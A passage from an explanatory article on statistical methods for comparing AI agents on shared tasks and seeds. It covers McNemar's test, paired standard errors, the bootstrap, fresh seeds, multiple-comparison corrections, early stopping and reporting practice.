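| A solves it | 82 | 28 | 110 |
| A fails | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

A solves 55% of the tasks and B solves 47%. McNemar's test uses only the 40 tasks that exactly one agent solved, 28 by A and 12 by B. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 12, in either direction, happens in 1.7% of sets of 40 fair tosses, so the p-value is 0.017.

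The same table shows what an unpaired formula throws away:

| Formula | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 14.2 points |
| Unpaired | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 17.8 points |

The unpaired formula ignores the covariance. The correlation here is 0.61, so an independent design would need about 513 tasks per agent to match the precision of the paired result from 200. An evaluator who shares tasks and seeds but uses the unpaired formula loses that precision. Sharma's intervals for the simulated economy show the same loss on a larger scale, since both sets of intervals came from the same 44 runs.

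McNemar's test can also show that a gap between agents does not come from the tasks they share. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 9.5% for two agents and 21.4% for a third. On the 70 prompts with grades for all three, however, it finds no significant difference and reports that disagreements were evenly split for every pair. If the split was exactly even, the agents passed the same number of the 70 prompts, and the 12-point gap must come from prompts outside that set.

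#### Bootstrapping over tasks

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The evaluator draws n tasks at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats, keeps every run by both agents on each drawn task, and computes the average difference between the agents. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing tasks separately for each agent would undo the pairing.

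Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. It is more useful when the score is a ratio or a median, or when the tasks come in groups. It is risky with few observations. Jarmak cites Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, who studied its false-positive rate in small samples and prefer a t-test. With 15 tasks, the paired t interval is a better default than the bootstrap.

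*OpenGameEval* compared 13 models on 84 tasks with 16 attempts each. For the median pair of models, the smallest lead it could detect with 80% power was 9.2 points. Even unlimited attempts would only lower this to 7.4 points at best, because at most about a third of the variance can come from differences between repeated attempts at the same task.

The researchers also checked the bootstrap against the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, and the two agreed on 75 of 78 pairs. They can disagree when an agent wins narrowly on most tasks but loses badly on a few, because it may do well on ranks and still have the lower average.

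NIST suggests another approach, generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. In a comparison of two agents, the mixed model must allow A's lead over B to vary from task to task. Otherwise it leaves out the task variance and the interval will be too narrow.

### Choosing seeds and replacing them

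A test that uses only one seed compares the agents under only one set of circumstances. Suppose the seed of a simulated shop decides whether the year brings a boom or a recession, each equally likely. Agent A leads by 10 points in a boom and trails by 6 in a recession, so its true average lead is 2 points. A test with one seed will show a lead of about 10 or a deficit of about 6, no matter how many tasks it includes.

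Reusing the same seeds during development can also exaggerate gains. If a developer tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, and each result has an independent standard error of 3 points, the best will look about 5.6 points better than it is, on average. The developer then keeps that prompt partly because it suits those seeds. Repeating the test on the same seeds would reproduce the false gain, while using new seeds would usually remove most of it.

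Developers can reuse a fixed seed list while they work, which makes successive versions easy to compare, but the final test needs fresh seeds. The evaluator should draw them only after freezing both agents, and should leave the pilot runs out of the final average. A simulator can easily generate new seeds, but they do not help if an agent has learned the tasks themselves, so the final test should also use new tasks where possible.

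Official guidance applies the same principle to test questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of government AI evaluation bodies, calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests exploring with two to five items and, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70% to 80% of the data and keeping 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. These shares work poorly for small agent benchmarks. Keeping 30% of 500 tasks leaves 150 for the final evaluation. With the budget example's assumptions and a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable lead would then be 8.8 points.

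### Comparing more than two agents

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would show a false difference on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, each one needs about 2.1 times as many tasks to keep the same power. Comparing nine new agents with one existing agent takes only nine comparisons, and each needs 1.7 times as many tasks.

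Sharing random numbers also helps when comparing several systems. Yang and Nelson (1991), in *Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures*, adapted three standard methods to use shared random numbers. Tukey's method compares every pair, Hsu's compares each system with the best of the others, and Dunnett's compares each with a chosen baseline. The adapted methods were more likely to produce intervals that contained the true difference and excluded zero when a difference existed. Dunnett's method is the best fit when the only goal is to replace an existing agent, since comparing the losing candidates with each other would reduce precision.

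*Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation* (Nelson and Matejcik, 1995) gives two procedures for choosing a single winner. The user sets an indifference zone, which is the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and a required chance of choosing the best system when its lead is larger than that. One procedure uses the Bonferroni correction and always provides at least the required chance. The other is exact if the differences between all pairs of systems have the same variance, a condition called sphericity, but may otherwise provide slightly less than the required chance. A set of AI agents will often violate sphericity, because two versions of one model are usually more alike than models from different companies.

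Chen (2001), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection*, tried shared random numbers with two older procedures that assume independent runs. Both use a pilot to decide how many more runs each system needs. In a test with ten systems and a 90% target, the newer procedure chose the best system 94.2% of the time with separate numbers and 99.8% with shared ones, using roughly 1,250 runs either way. This was close to a best case because the shared noise was identical in all ten systems. Chen also shows that with three or more systems, sharing can reduce the chance of choosing correctly even when it makes every pairwise comparison more precise.

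*Terminal Agents* (2026) gives a simple example of how to analyse pass-or-fail results. It first used Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test, to check whether three coding agents differed at all on the same tasks. They did, on both benchmarks and with both models tested. It then compared the agents in pairs using Holm's correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and a looser one to each p-value after it. Only one pair differed significantly on each benchmark, and it was not the same pair.

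### Stopping early

Stopping a test early saves money when runs are expensive, but repeatedly checking for a significant difference raises the false positive rate. An evaluator who checks at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, will find a false difference in about 14% of tests between equal agents. Planning the five checks and requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each brings the total back to 5%.

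Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, allow a check after every observation. Their method calculates the probability that the planned test would end with a significant result if the remaining data came from equally good agents, and stops the test when that probability is high enough. If the agents are equal, the probability starts at the planned test's significance level and does not rise on average. A probability that starts at 4% can therefore reach 80% in at most 0.04/0.80, or 5%, of such tests.

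A betting score offers a simpler way to monitor single pass-or-fail runs. The evaluator starts two scores at 1. When only A solves a task, the evaluator multiplies the first score by 1.4 and the second by 0.6. When only B solves it, the multipliers are swapped. Other tasks leave both scores unchanged. If the agents are equally good, neither score tends to grow, and the chance that their average ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the average reaches 20.

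This flexibility reduces the test's power. In the 200-task example, with a split of 28 to 12, the average score would be 13.4 at the end. The test would have to continue, although McNemar's test with a fixed sample gave a p-value of 0.017.

Robotics researchers face similar costs and have developed more efficient methods. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a method for comparing two robot control programs when the maximum number of trials is small and fixed in advance. *AnyRank* (2026) extends early stopping to rankings of several programs. It avoids correcting for every pair at once, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of programs. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) keeps a set of candidates that might be the best and removes the weaker ones as data arrive. Before choosing one of these methods, an evaluator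 should check that it can use paired data. If it can't, early stopping may save less than pairing would have.

The evaluator should run the tasks in random order and count the pairs in that order, not in the order they finish. Quick runs may come from easier tasks, so counting them first could favour the agent that does better on easy tasks.

### What to report

A reader needs to know what the two agents shared, because "the same seed" can mean anything from the same starting files to the same random noise for every token.

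| Part of the test | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Tasks | How the evaluator chose them, how many there were, and whether the result covers only this list |
| Starting state | Whether both agents began from identical copies, including any memory |
| Environment | Which events the seed controlled, and whether draws stayed matched after the agents acted differently |
| Text sampling | Shared or separate noise, and the settings used |
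| Tools and users | Live, cached, recorded or simulated, and how many requests had no match |
| Limits and grader | Time, memory and token limits, and whether the same grader judged both runs |
| Seeds | How many, when the evaluator drew them, and whether either developer had seen them |
| Missing runs | How many failed for technical reasons, by agent, and what happened to the other run in the pair |

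*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, has an unusually clear protocol. Every method gets the same 300 seeds in each environment. A seed fixes the hidden starting state, the errors in what the agent observes and any other chance events. Each language-model method repeats every episode with three sampling seeds, for 900 episodes per environment. These 900 episodes therefore cover only 300 independent sets of circumstances.

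Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores, which others can use to plan their own tests. The report should also name the unit of analysis and list every planned comparison and every early look at the data.

Error bars also need a description of the uncertainty they measure. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) repeatedly splits a fixed pool of task families into different groups, and warns that the resulting standard errors measure only how much the results depend on the split. It resamples the families to describe uncertainty about new ones.

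NAAIMES formally excludes agent tests from its guidance but says that many of its practices apply to them. It recommends several trials per item, a power analysis and small test runs before the full evaluation. It also asks evaluators to keep complete logs, with the model version, provider, code version and settings, and to mark whether each run was for debugging, development or the final test. It considers it best practice to preregister a study, which means settling the method before collecting data. Preregistration is especially valuable in a paired test, because an evaluator who has seen the results could otherwise choose the pairing, unit or stopping point that makes the preferred agent look better. NIST's draft guidance, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), covers both agents and language models and includes a section on analysing and reporting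 results.
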